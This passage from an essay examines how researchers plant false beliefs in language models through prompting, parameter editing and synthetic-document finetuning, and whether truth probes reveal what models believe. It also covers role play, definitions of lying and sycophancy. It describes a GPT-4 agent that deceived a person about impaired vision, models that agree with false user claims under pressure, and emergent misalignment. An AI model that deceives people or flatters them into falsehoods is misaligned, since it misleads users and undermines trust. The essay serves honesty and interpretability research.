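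Nobody knows exactly what a model learned from its ordinary training text. In this study, the researchers chose the claims, knew they were false and could check what the model said about them before planting them. They still couldn't assume that the model believed the claims afterwards. *Did you lie?* (2026) accepts that a model will probably take in a plausible fact stated in its prompt, but doubts that this works as well for a false or implausible one. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers have to check a belief planted by training with the same methods as any other belief, and that the result may still come from a model playing a role.

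### Twenty-four claims and three ways to plant them

Slocum and colleagues graded their claims by how strongly they conflicted with what the model had already learned. The cutoff in the table is the date when the model's training text ends.

| Grade | Number | Example | What the model knew before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Cakes bake at 450°F; gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic facts that contradict the claim |
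| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical facts that contradict it on a closer look |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 | That the event went the other way |
| After the cutoff | 5 | Syria's government crushed the uprising of December 2024 | Nothing about the event |

They turned each claim into a story of several paragraphs, with causes, evidence and consequences, because a bare statement leaves too much unspecified. A model told only that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, would have to work out whether a year still lasts 365 days.

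The simplest way to plant a claim was prompting, which leaves the network unchanged. Another language model wrote 20 system prompts (text that a model reads before the conversation starts), each arguing for the claim as persuasively as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one.

Mechanistic editing changes the network's parameters by direct calculation. The AlphaEdit algorithm finds a layer that holds an association, such as that between cake baking and 350°F. It then computes an update that replaces 350°F with 450°F and is designed to leave a large set of other facts unchanged. It handles only short statements of this form, so the researchers had to break each story into single sentences.

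Synthetic document finetuning continues a model's training on invented documents. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 texts of about 500 tokens each that treated the claim as established, such as academic papers, news articles and textbook passages. This cost about $80 per claim. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages, because models trained only on the invented documents tended to bring up the claim in unrelated answers. By default, they planted one claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

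### Relying on a claim in distant tasks

To measure breadth, the researchers set tasks that depended on a claim without stating it. For the cake claim, they asked models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen and estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run. A separate language model judged whether each response better fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses.

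Prompted and document-trained models relied on the planted claims in these tasks, but they relied much less on egregious claims when the task was practical, such as writing code. Edited models usually picked up one aspect of a claim and didn't connect it to anything else. One planted claim was that traders unconsciously favor prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When the researchers asked whether a finance degree should require psychology courses, the prompted and document-trained models recommended them and cited the invented study behind the claim. The edited model weighed both sides without mentioning the study.

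A model's direct answers did not reliably show how widely it would use a planted claim. A model trained on paraphrases of a single account repeated the claim when asked about as readily as one trained on varied documents, but used it much less in indirect tasks. This supports the dispositionalists' view that one answer shows only one disposition.

Broad changes in behavior don't always come from the content of the planted belief. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models trained to regard themselves as incapable, worthless or unlovable. In most of the models, training them to see themselves as incapable raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by 6.8 to 15.8 percentage points, compared with at most 3.2 for the other two beliefs. We would expect this difference if the models had taken in the belief's content. But measures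 such as confidence and giving up on hard problems changed with any negative belief, so they are weak evidence of which belief a model has.

### Defending a claim under challenge

A model could use a claim everywhere and still give it up as soon as someone questioned it, so Slocum and colleagues told models they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked models to find the errors in a passage that stated the planted claim, and had another language model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

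Prompted models often abandoned the false claims when challenged. In one example, after the warning about false training, a prompted model correctly said that the Kansas amendment had failed, while a document-trained model repeated the invented result of 52% to 48%. Document-trained models kept most of their false claims under all these challenges and sometimes tried to convince their opponent.

The planted beliefs were weakest for egregious claims. When the researchers showed models the false and true accounts together and asked which was more likely, neither prompted nor document-trained models reliably chose the false one if the claim was egregious. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when it had to criticize a passage containing it.

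Longer reasoning didn't weaken the planted claims. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on six of them, including the cake claim, and had it reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering. It switched between the false and true claims partway through its reasoning at most 10% of the time. In one transcript, it wrote that 350°F was the common advice but still chose 450°F.

Whether a model keeps asserting a claim is an ambiguous sign of belief, because a reasonable believer gives up a claim when the evidence against it is good enough. The researchers had document-trained models find the true account through a simulated web search, and the models became much less likely to assert the planted claims. When a model with no planted claim found a false account in the same way, it moved toward the falsehood by a similar amount for most types of claim. These models seem to defer to authoritative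 text whether or not it is true, so giving up the 450°F claim after reading a reference work doesn't show that a model never believed it. Giving up the claim after merely being asked to think again is better evidence that the model never believed it.

One test varied the stakes, which is how Friedman and Duede would separate belief from acceptance. The researchers told an ordinary model to pretend that a planted claim was true, and it did so convincingly on most questions. They then set up situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm. When the claim was subtle or pre-cutoff, the pretending model dropped it much more often than document-trained models did. The document-trained models treated the claim as fact, even where acting on it worked against one of their own aims.

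Training on a false claim may also make a model more credulous about other claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, measured how confidently models called real things "real" and invented ones "fictional". Models trained on documents about a single false claim lost much of their ability to tell the two apart. So when such a model defends the 450°F claim, the cause may partly be this general loss, and not only one new belief.

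### Two probes that give opposite verdicts

Slocum and colleagues first trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 true and false statements about what category something belongs to, such as whether a named airline is a company. For each planted claim, they applied the probe to the planted answer and the correct answer in a set of multiple-choice questions. A question counted in favor of the claim if the probe classed the planted answer as true and the correct answer as false. The claim's score was the percentage of questions that counted in its favor.

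The probe gave high scores to claims planted by prompts and by documents, apart from the most egregious ones. Although it was trained on factually correct labels, it classed false claims as true once the researchers had persuaded or trained a model to accept them. This is further evidence that such a probe doesn't simply follow the facts. The warning about false training lowered the scores of prompted claims more than those of claims planted by documents, and the models' answers showed the same pattern.

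Next they tested whether any direction in the activations distinguishes planted falsehoods from truths. They planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 topics on which they had planted nothing. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics to separate claims that are actually true from those that are actually false, tested it on the remaining topic, and repeated this for every topic. The probe had to classify planted falsehoods as false and planted truths as true, so it couldn't succeed just by detecting that a claim came from invented documents.

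These probes detected most of the planted falsehoods. They missed only claims planted by documents, namely every post-cutoff claim and three of the five pre-cutoff claims. The model had little or no knowledge that contradicted these claims. Models tended to find the post-cutoff claims plausible even before planting, so the lack of a detectable difference is less impressive than it seems.

For many claims, whether a model's answer conflicts with a probe depends on which probe the researchers use. If a model says that Roman concrete repairs itself with methane, a probe trained on general knowledge will probably classify the statement as true, but a probe trained to detect planted falsehoods will probably classify it as false.

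Slocum and colleagues warn that "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief". Their probe may have picked up traces of how the model learned a claim, and the model may still believe that claim.

To see what the probe was using, they broke its direction down into simpler features.

| Feature active on | Effect on the probe's verdict | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories, false statements about geography and history | Toward "false" | The claim resembles known falsehoods |
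| Impossible "what if" questions, such as how long a snail would take to go around the moon | Toward "false" | The model represents the claim somewhat like a hypothesis |
| What is normal, typical or cautious | Toward "true" | The documents presented the planted claim as surprising |

The invented documents contained far more words for surprise than ordinary web pages. A model could therefore represent "cakes bake at 450°F" as surprising without doubting it. The planted truths may not control for this, because a language model writing about a true claim may be less likely to call it unexpected. The features for known falsehoods are harder to explain this way, and they may reflect facts the model learned earlier and still represents.

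The behavioral results also come mainly from a 70-billion-parameter model with one planted claim, whereas the results from the probe for planted falsehoods come from an 8-billion-parameter model that had 40 planted claims and was trained without the extra web pages. Smaller models in the study held planted claims about as firmly as larger ones or less firmly. We therefore can't be sure that the claims a model defended best were also detectable in that model.

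### How the three views judge planted claims

Suppose a model acts on a claim and defends it, but a probe can identify the claim as planted. Subtle claims planted by documents come closest to this pattern. A dispositionalist should say that the model believes such a claim, because it uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it, applies it in other languages and argues for it. The difference the probe detects in the activations matters only if it changes what the model would do. The inverse cube law, which the model used in calculations but rejected when criticizing a text, is a case of in-between belief.

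Interpretationists reach the same conclusion by comparing two combinations of beliefs and desires that could explain the model's answers. Either the model believes the planted claim and wants to be helpful, or it knows the truth and wants to play along. Only the first combination predicts that the model will keep the claim when a wrong answer would cause harm, and the document-trained models tended to do this for subtle and pre-cutoff claims.

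A representationalist needs to know what role the detectable difference plays. If it works as a label meaning "suppose that", the model is entertaining the claim rather than believing it. An experiment by Slocum and colleagues counts against this. They trained a model on conversations in which its instructions presented a claim as false and told it to pretend otherwise, and the model stopped asserting the claim once they removed the instructions. But training on documents that carried a warning that they were false still planted every grade of claim except the egregious ones. If the model had stored those claims as pretence, they should have disappeared too. A more direct test would be to strengthen the "suppose that" signal and see whether the model begins to hedge about Roman concrete. If it does, the signal works as doubt. If changing the signal has no effect on anything the model says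 or does, it is another unused signal, and the model believes the claim that guides its behavior.

The reverse pattern is a claim that an ordinary truth probe classifies as true but that the model drops when challenged. Claims planted by prompts often behave this way. An interpretationist can say that the model knows the truth and wants to follow its instructions, so it goes along with the system prompt until it is told to answer from common sense. But the persuasive prompts didn't ask for pretence, so the model may have believed the claim on thin evidence and then changed its mind. Repeating the high-stakes test with these prompts would help separate the two explanations.

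A dispositionalist doesn't have to choose between them. The model had some of a believer's tendencies for part of a conversation, and removing the prompt would restore all its earlier ones. It is more accurate to say the prompt masked the model's belief in 350°F than replaced it.

This pattern is a greater problem for representationalists who rely on probes. If a probe classifying a claim as true is enough for belief, the prompted model believed the false claim until it was warned. But if the model only accepted the claim for the conversation, the probe doesn't distinguish belief from acceptance. The drop in the probe's score after the warning fits both accounts, so a representationalist would also need the high-stakes test.

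### Later attempts to measure and strengthen planted beliefs

Sutradhar and Roger tried to make claims in a prompt behave like claims learned in training. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false claims, putting each claim in a marked slot in the prompt. They then used the same slot for a claim the model had never seen and counted how often the model acted on it without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this happened 9% of the time with the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

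On questions about consequences, the new model did nearly as well as models trained on the particular claim, except for post-cutoff events. Claims about such events had been among the easiest to plant with documents, but the new model knew only what the prompt stated about them, and it often said so. It also backed down more readily when a user twice insisted that it was wrong.

Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into the words they push the model toward. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared. The original model's activations pointed toward such words when its prompt contained a false claim, but the newly trained model's did not. This seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that an ordinary truth probe classifies prompted claims as true. But Slocum and colleagues used a larger model and the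 most persuasive of 20 prompts, and they applied their probe to short multiple-choice answers. Sutradhar and Roger had the original model read text that the newly trained model had written, because the original model wouldn't go along with the claim. A prompted claim may therefore look true on one internal test and false on another.

Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on claims without mentioning the prompt, and its score rose again on most tests. They warn that this makes the score harder to trust, since the model may only have learned not to mention its source. An interpretationist would have a similar problem, because the reward trains the behavior that would otherwise count as evidence of belief. When Sutradhar and Roger write that a model believes something, they mean only that it behaves as if it does.

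Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of fragile belief in the activations, using ordinary rather than planted claims. Their probe sorts statements into true, false and neither. For a claim P that the probe classes as true, they define

stability(P) = (statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (all statements x)

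Here x ranges over the other statements that the probe doesn't class as false. Pr(P | x) is the probe's probability of "true" for a sentence of the form "Given x, P", and t is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements it classes as true. If the probability for "Oslo is in Norway" stays above t for 45 of 50 values of x, the claim's stability is 0.9.

Across 12 models, a claim's probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability. Dies and colleagues then repeatedly challenged the models on claims with the same probability. The less stable claims shifted more on average in 83.3% of model-subject combinations. If this holds for planted claims, an ordinary probe could label both a prompted claim and a document-planted claim "true" even though they differ in how well they hold up alongside the model's other beliefs. Representationalists could then look for a prompted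 claim's fragility in the activations before anyone challenged it. However, the probe may be partly reacting to the unusual wording of "Given x, P" rather than to support from the model's other beliefs.

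## Whether the network, the conversation or the character holds the belief

When researchers train a model on a false claim, it may come to believe the claim or may only be playing someone who does. This matters for every conflict between a probe and an answer, because opposite beliefs are a puzzle only if one believer holds both. An actor playing a medieval astronomer tells the audience that the Sun goes around the Earth. He is neither lying nor mistaken, because he is voicing his character's belief while knowing that the Earth goes around the Sun.

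A language model will answer that the Earth orbits the Sun, then give the opposite answer when asked to play Aristotle. If a truth probe classifies Aristotle's statement as false, we could assign the answer to the character and the internal signal to the network that plays him. The two would then not conflict, because they would belong to different subjects.

The comparison is weak because we can ask the actor about astronomy after the play, but we may never be able to talk to a network outside all of its roles. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that networks first learn to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. If so, "Canberra" is as much a character's line as "Sydney" is. Evidence that the network itself believes something would have to be a signal that stays the same whichever character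 is speaking.

### Candidates for the believer

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, doubts that simple chatbots have beliefs. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), he and two co-authors proposed describing a chatbot as playing a character, or as a mixture of the many characters it could be playing. He added in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) that such a system doesn't literally believe things but can usefully be thought of as simulating something that does. One reason for his doubt is that a chatbot that only exchanges text can't check whether a pot is full of water. He wrote in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that this caution matters less as systems gain access to images and the web and can run programs. Many current systems have all three abilities.

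Anyone who thinks a model's knowledge is in its weights would naturally attribute its beliefs to the trained network, since every conversation uses the same weights. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), the philosopher David Chalmers rejects this view, arguing that a network is an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different contexts for any one set of beliefs to fit. Goldstein and Lederman, who defend a form of interpretationism, agree on the last point. But if the differences in behavior come only from role play, one constant set of beliefs plus the identity of the current character might still predict every answer.

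In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favors the conversation as the holder of beliefs, or at least of "quasi-beliefs". A system has these if we can interpret its behavior as that of a believer, whether or not its beliefs are real. They belong to a thread, the series of computations that carries on one conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* recounts his comparison of a thread to an online shopping cart, which is real and lasting even though it runs on computers around the world. As under pure interpretationism, a probe could be evidence of a quasi-belief but couldn't overrule the behavior.

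Jonathan Birch objects that almost nothing connects one step of a conversation to the next except the text so far, so the lasting partner we seem to talk to is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention also carries information from the activations at earlier tokens. When Anthropic's model Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", a signal for "rabbit" appeared before Claude began the new line, and attention carried that signal forward until Claude wrote the word.

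The same example counts against attributing beliefs to threads that pass from one network to another. The new network receives only the text and computes its own activations, so it may settle on a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin therefore prefer one network running one conversation, which they call a virtual instance. Goldstein and Lederman also attribute beliefs and desires to instances, and expect them to be helpful, honest and harmless while pursuing any goals in the prompt. Beckmann and Butlin point out that this view doesn't predict that a conversation can drift, without anyone asking, into a character with other beliefs and values.

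Chalmers has received emails from people who think that their long conversations with a language model brought out a conscious being, which he calls "Aura". Beckmann and Butlin use Aura to introduce two more candidates. On the instance-persona view, a mind lasts as long as one character is active in one conversation, so a conversation that drifts from the assistant to Aura contains two minds. On the model-persona view, Aura is the set of mechanisms that produces that character in a given network, so a user who loses an account and later brings out Aura from the same network finds the same mind.

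A character's beliefs usually fit together better than those of a whole network, which makes them more useful for prediction. But Aura in one conversation remembers nothing from another. If two users tell Aura contradictory news in separate conversations, the model-persona view implies that one mind believes both reports. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this mind would have many separate branches, and that contradictions between them are no stranger than one person believing different things at different times. A different difficulty for the instance-persona view is that its new mind would begin with full access to the old one's memories.

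Birch would also deny that characters have minds, since he thinks they are the user's projections. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) argues that characters have mental states and persist. The two-subject reading depends mainly on whether a network tracks the truth separately from what its characters say.

### Signals that stay put

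The main evidence that it does comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, which had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For each character, the researchers wrote 120 false statements the character would have accepted and 120 on similar topics the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a substance physicists no longer believe exists.

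The researchers induced the characters by prompting, by examples and by several kinds of training. Ordinary role-play training used 300 questions and answers in character. Deeper character training started from a written description of the character's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer replies that matched it, and then trained the model on self-descriptions in that voice. For comparison, they produced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model malicious in general.

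They rescaled the probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true statements averaged 1. They also challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and asked questions whose answers depended on the false claim. These are the results for Llama.

| Training | Rise in probe score for false claims | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in further reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
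| Ordinary role-play | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row uses different claims, and its probe score covers only those that deny or praise historical atrocities.

After ordinary role-play training, Llama identified itself as the character 98% of the time. Yet claims that only people of the character's era believed still scored 0.43, against 0.86 for claims that were accepted then and are true today. This supports the view that there are two subjects, where Darwin says that the aether exists while something else represents the claim as false. But the model often gave up the claim while still talking as Darwin, which we would not expect of someone who held Darwin's views. The character seems to determine how the model talks, while whatever plays him determines how long it defends a claim.

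*ANIMASK* (2026) found a similar split in behavior. It replayed interactive stories and compared the model's choice at each decision with and without the character's profile. Where the choices differed, the model was more cautious without the profile. How well a character answered interview questions about itself didn't predict how much its profile changed its choices, so what a character says about itself can be a poor guide to what governs its actions.

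Deeper character training and emergent misalignment changed the internal truth signal as well as the answers. As the signal shifts toward the character's answers, it becomes less plausible that the network and the character hold separate beliefs, because less inside the network disagrees with the character.

### Signals that follow the role

In Lampinen, Li and colleagues' *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), conversation alone was enough to reverse a truth signal. The researchers put yes/no questions to Gemma 3 27B, read the activations at both possible answers, and trained a probe to score the factual answer higher. For a set of questions q with a correct answer a⁺ and an incorrect answer a⁻, they defined

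margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where φ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability. If the correct answer to one question scores 3 and the wrong one −2, that question adds 5. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, it adds −3, and the probe now rates the wrong answer as more factual.

Whether the network and the character seem to hold separate beliefs can depend on the choice of probe. In a warm-up experiment, researchers told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and gave it examples of false answers. Its accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 12%, and the margin of a probe trained on ordinary questions also reversed. The researchers suspected that this probe detected which answer the model was supposed to give, so they trained a new one on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day questions, which required it to find a signal that tracked the facts in both. The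 original probe's reversal suggests that the network and the character are a single believer, whereas a probe that succeeds on the mixture would suggest that the network keeps track of the truth while playing the role.

Even the sturdier probe reversed in longer conversations. In one, an AI discussed chakras (energy centers in some spiritual traditions) and ended up calling itself a god. Gemma hadn't written this conversation, but the researchers replayed it as if it had. On questions related to the conversation, Gemma's accuracy fell from 78% to 0% and the margin became negative. On general science questions, accuracy was still 95% and the margin stayed roughly the same. The answers and the signal changed together, so they didn't conflict in a way that would call for a second believer.

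Lampinen and colleagues also replayed an argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious. The probe's output swung back and forth depending on which side the model was speaking for. If the conversation as a whole held the belief, that belief would have changed at every turn. A simpler reading is that the signal tracked the current character's view, and Lampinen and colleagues attribute the swings to role play rather than to changes in what the model knows or believes. The topic is a poor test of truth, though, because the correct answers about consciousness are in dispute.

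Writing about a believer seems to affect the signals much less than speaking as one. After Gemma appeared to have written a story about a civilization inside the Sun, its signals barely changed, and a story about a conscious language model with its own name shifted them somewhat more.

The experiments covered few conversations. The effects were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and nearly absent in a 4-billion one. Lampinen and colleagues also read the signal after the answer was in place, so they couldn't easily test whether the signal helps cause answers.

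### Why the results differ

The two studies used different models, topics and probes, and they read the activations in different places. In the historical study, the statement appeared in the user's message. Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment that suggests this could matter. They found a direction in Qwen 3 32B's activations that separates the assistant from other characters, and measured activations along it during a conversation that led the model toward Aura. When they pushed the activations back toward the assistant during the model's replies, the activations at the user's words hardly changed. During the user's turns, the direction seemed to represent the user. But the historical study got much the same results with the statements in the model's own turn, so where the activations were read can't fully explain the difference between the studies.

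Beckmann and Butlin distinguish shallow roles from deeper personas, which are stable characters that a network tends to settle into. They count the helpful assistant as a persona but not Darwin, whom the assistant merely plays. An assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, refuses harmful requests, whereas a model that has taken on Voldemort more deeply complies with them. On this account, the signal that does not change when the assistant plays Darwin belongs to the assistant rather than to the bare network. In the chakra conversation, the persona itself may have changed, and the signal with it.

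Another of their experiments shows how a conversation could sustain such a change. After an Aura conversation, Qwen called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times they asked who it was. They then edited the stored activations that attention reads from the model's earlier replies, shifting them by about 15% along the assistant direction without changing the text. The model now called itself a language model all ten times. This result is preliminary, comes from one model, and concerns how the model describes itself rather than what it takes to be true about the world. To test the proposal properly, researchers could run the Darwin prompts and the chakra conversation on the same network with the same probe.

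### When a character can take the blame

The two-subject reading, which treats the network and the character as separate believers, is too easy to apply. Whenever a model says something false, we can attribute the statement to a character who sincerely believes it, and not to the network. If we always do this, we can never conclude that a model lied or was mistaken.

Before we attribute a false belief to a character, we need evidence for the character besides the false answer. That evidence could be a prompt that asks the model to answer as Darwin, or a pattern of answers we would expect from Darwin, such as knowing nothing about DNA. In the Sting case, nobody assigned a role, and we have only one answer. We would be inventing a character who believes that Sting is a police officer to explain that answer, and the character wouldn't help us predict any others.

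The two-subject reading, which attributes separate beliefs to the network and the character, also requires evidence that the network has beliefs. If a signal stays the same when the model changes roles and guides what the model says once a role ends, it is reasonable to attribute that signal to the network. An unused signal doesn't support the two-subject reading, because it affects nothing that any character says or does, and attributing it to the network doesn't make it a belief.

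Even when a character and whatever plays it are two separate subjects, the role doesn't always excuse a false statement. A theater audience knows that the actor is acting. A swindler who phones and claims to work for your bank is also playing a character, but he is lying, even though the character sincerely thinks he works there. Similarly, the GPT-4 agent that claimed to have impaired vision was playing a person who did, and the human solving its CAPTCHA didn't know it was playing a role. Attributing the claim to the character doesn't excuse whatever chose that character in order to mislead.

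The two-subject reading fits the pressured-agreement case less well, because the same assistant says "Canberra" when asked plainly and "Sydney" when the user insists. A new character would have to appear when the user objects. There is some basis for this, since Beckmann and Butlin cite work that found a direction for sycophancy among those that control a model's personality, so the pressure might push the model toward a flatterer. But a flatterer agrees with people whatever it believes. If the truth signal still marks "Sydney" as false while the flatterer speaks, and that signal guides its other choices, the flatterer is saying something it doesn't believe. If the signal reverses, as it did in the chakra conversation, the character may have come to believe that the capital is Sydney.

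## When to call the disagreement a lie, an error or a misidentified representation

A model that believes the capital of Australia is Canberra but tells an insistent user that it is Sydney may be lying. If the user has persuaded the model that the answer is Sydney, it is making an honest mistake. If an internal signal marks "Sydney" as false but doesn't represent the model's belief, anyone who cites that signal as evidence of a lie has misread the activations.

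A lie is an assertion of something the speaker believes to be false, and on most accounts the speaker must also intend to deceive. An honest error is a false assertion that doesn't go against what the speaker believes. A misidentified representation is an internal signal that someone wrongly takes for the model's belief, because it tracks something other than truth or doesn't play a belief's role.

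"Lie" and "honest error" describe the answer, while "misidentified representation" describes the signal, so two labels can apply to one conflict. Suppose a model says that Sting is a police officer and believes it, but a probe classifies the statement as false. The model's answer is an honest error. The probe is right about Sting, but its output isn't what the model believes, so a researcher who reports it as the model's belief has misidentified it. The same holds for every honest error that conflicts with a probe, as long as the model has one consistent belief about the question.

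### The conditions on lying

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys competing definitions of lying. On the traditional definition, to lie is to make a statement you believe is false to another person, intending that person to believe it is true. This definition has four conditions, and a conflict between a probe and an answer bears on only one of them, whether the speaker believes the statement is false.

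| Condition | What it requires | What a probe-answer conflict tells us |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The speaker states something in language | Nothing. A model that merely gives "yes" a high probability may not have stated anything. |
| Untruthfulness | The speaker believes the statement is false | Something, if the probe reads the model's belief |
| Addressee | The speaker makes the statement to another person | Nothing |
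| Intention to deceive | The speaker wants that person to believe the statement | Nothing |

A lie doesn't have to be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by saying that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade happens to be there. On the traditional definition, the prisoner lied, although what he said was true. A model could also lie with a correct answer if it wrongly believed the answer was false, so checking answers against the facts can't show which are lies.

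Many philosophers deny that lying requires an intention to deceive. In one of Mahon's examples, a witness gives false testimony because he is afraid of the defendant, and doesn't care whether anyone believes him. If he is lying, then a model that gives a false answer under pressure could be lying too, even without an intention to deceive the user.

Other philosophers also require an intention to deceive, but about what the speaker believes rather than about the claim itself. This definition fits flattery better than the traditional one. A user who insists the answer is Sydney already believes it, so the model hardly needs to convince her. But "yes, you're right" pleases her only if she thinks the model believes it too.

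Philosophers also disagree about whether speakers who have no opinion can lie. Some hold that a person who confidently states something she has no view about is lying, because she doesn't believe it. The definition in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) would also count her as lying, since it requires only that the speaker not believe the claim. The choice of definition matters for the conflicts that Liu and colleagues called confabulation, in which the model is confident and the probe is close to undecided. If the probe's uncertainty reflects the model's, these answers are lies on the broad definition but not on the traditional one.

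Some false statements are neither lies nor honest errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* lists jokes, metaphors, fiction and role play among them. But *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found that taking on a character only partly shifted the internal truth signal. The researchers describe the result as an intermediate state, neither plainly honest nor deceptive.

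A false statement can also be a reflex. *Did you lie?* gives the hypothetical example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. The model might still believe that the sky is blue, it might have come to believe that it is green, or it might have learned to produce the words without any sense that they are false. People do something similar to the last of these when they say "left" and mean "right". We can call a false statement a lapse if the speaker's belief didn't produce it and it isn't meant to mislead.

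### Do models notice the error and agree anyway?

Pressured agreement looks more like lying than the Sting case does. Pandey makes the strongest claim about it, concluding that models "register the error and agree anyway". Pandey built two tasks from pairs of right and wrong answers to trivia questions, with no fact appearing in both tasks. In one, a user says what she believes the answer is and asks whether she is correct. In the other, the model judges whether a statement is true or false.

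For each attention head, Pandey measured how much the head's output differed between right and wrong answers. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the 15 heads with the largest differences in one task were also among the top 15 in the other task, compared with about one expected by chance. Across twelve open-weight models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%. When Pandey instructed seven of the models to lie, many of the same heads stood out again.

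Pandey then set the output of the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero. The model went from agreeing with 28% of users' false claims to agreeing with 81%, but its accuracy on the true/false task barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

Pandey takes these figures to show that the heads control deference and not knowledge. The figures are also evidence against treating the signal in the heads as the model's belief. If the model's judgments about facts depended on these heads, silencing them should have damaged those judgments. The heads may instead pass on a judgment that other parts of the network make, like a bank clerk who carries fraud warnings to the cashiers. If the clerk stays home, the cashiers accept bad checks, but the fraud department's files are as accurate as before.

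Representationalists could still say that the model believes the user is wrong, if they find that belief elsewhere. By a rough calculation, the silenced model does seem to agree with some claims that it can recognize as false. Suppose half of the test statements are true, and the model knows some of the facts and guesses at the rest. An accuracy of 70% then means that it knows 40% of them and guesses correctly on half of the other 60%. It agreed with 81 of every 100 false claims, and at most 60 of those can be claims it doesn't know, so it must know that at least 21 are false.

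The same calculation gives a weaker result for the undamaged model. An accuracy of 69% means it knows 38% of the facts and guesses on the other 62%. It agreed with 28% of the false claims, and all of those could concern facts it didn't know. These numbers are approximate, because knowledge comes in degrees and the two tasks used different wording, but they show that agreeing with a false claim may reflect ignorance.

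Other papers guard against this. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts an agreement as sycophantic only if the model answered a neutral version of the question correctly. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) keeps only facts that a model judged correctly. Pandey describes no such filter.

The evidence that models register the error also comes from an average over all the false claims. Gemma-2-2B agreed with only 28% of them, so most of that average comes from cases where it did not agree. We need to know what the signal did in the cases where it agreed.

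Pandey compared the two groups layer by layer. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the gap between the groups in the model's internal lean toward the correct reply was widest in the later-middle or late layers and narrower at the end. Pandey interprets this as the model working out the right answer and then overriding it. But the comparison measures only the difference between the groups, which could look the same if the model had never marked the claims it agreed with as false. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap was widest at the final layer, so there was no sign of a late override.

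The effect of silencing the heads also varies between models. Qwen3-8B had agreed with every false claim, and silencing its shared heads lowered its agreement by 61 percentage points instead of raising it. Its accuracy on the true/false task was 50% before and after, which is what guessing would give if half of the statements were true, so there is little evidence that its factual judgment survived. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the heads' output with its average had no clear effect. Pandey suggests that large models store the information in several places, and removing the whole sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised that model's agreement by 10.5 points.

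What the direction represents is also unclear. When Pandey translated it into words, one end gave "neither", "none" and "nothing" and the other gave "yup", "agreed" and "yes", which sounds more like rejecting or endorsing a claim than like falsity or truth. Agreement about matters of opinion, however, used many of the same heads but an almost perpendicular direction, so the first direction isn't a general signal for saying yes or no.

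Pandey uses "lying" only in a mechanistic sense, for a signal that separates true assertions from false ones, and makes no claim about intent. The results show that many models contain information relevant to resisting a false claim, and that in some models this information changes whether they resist, but they don't show that the models lie in the ordinary sense.

### Giving in on facts and giving in on opinions

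A signal that appears when a model gives in to a user may mark the giving in and not the falsehood of the model's answer. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared two kinds of conversation that help distinguish these. In one, the user makes a false claim, the model corrects it, and the user pushes back. In the other, the user states a strong opinion, the model stays neutral, and the user pushes back in the same way. The researchers then sorted the model's replies by whether it had given in.

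They trained one probe on each kind of conversation and then tested both probes on both kinds. The table gives their AUCs.

| Trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

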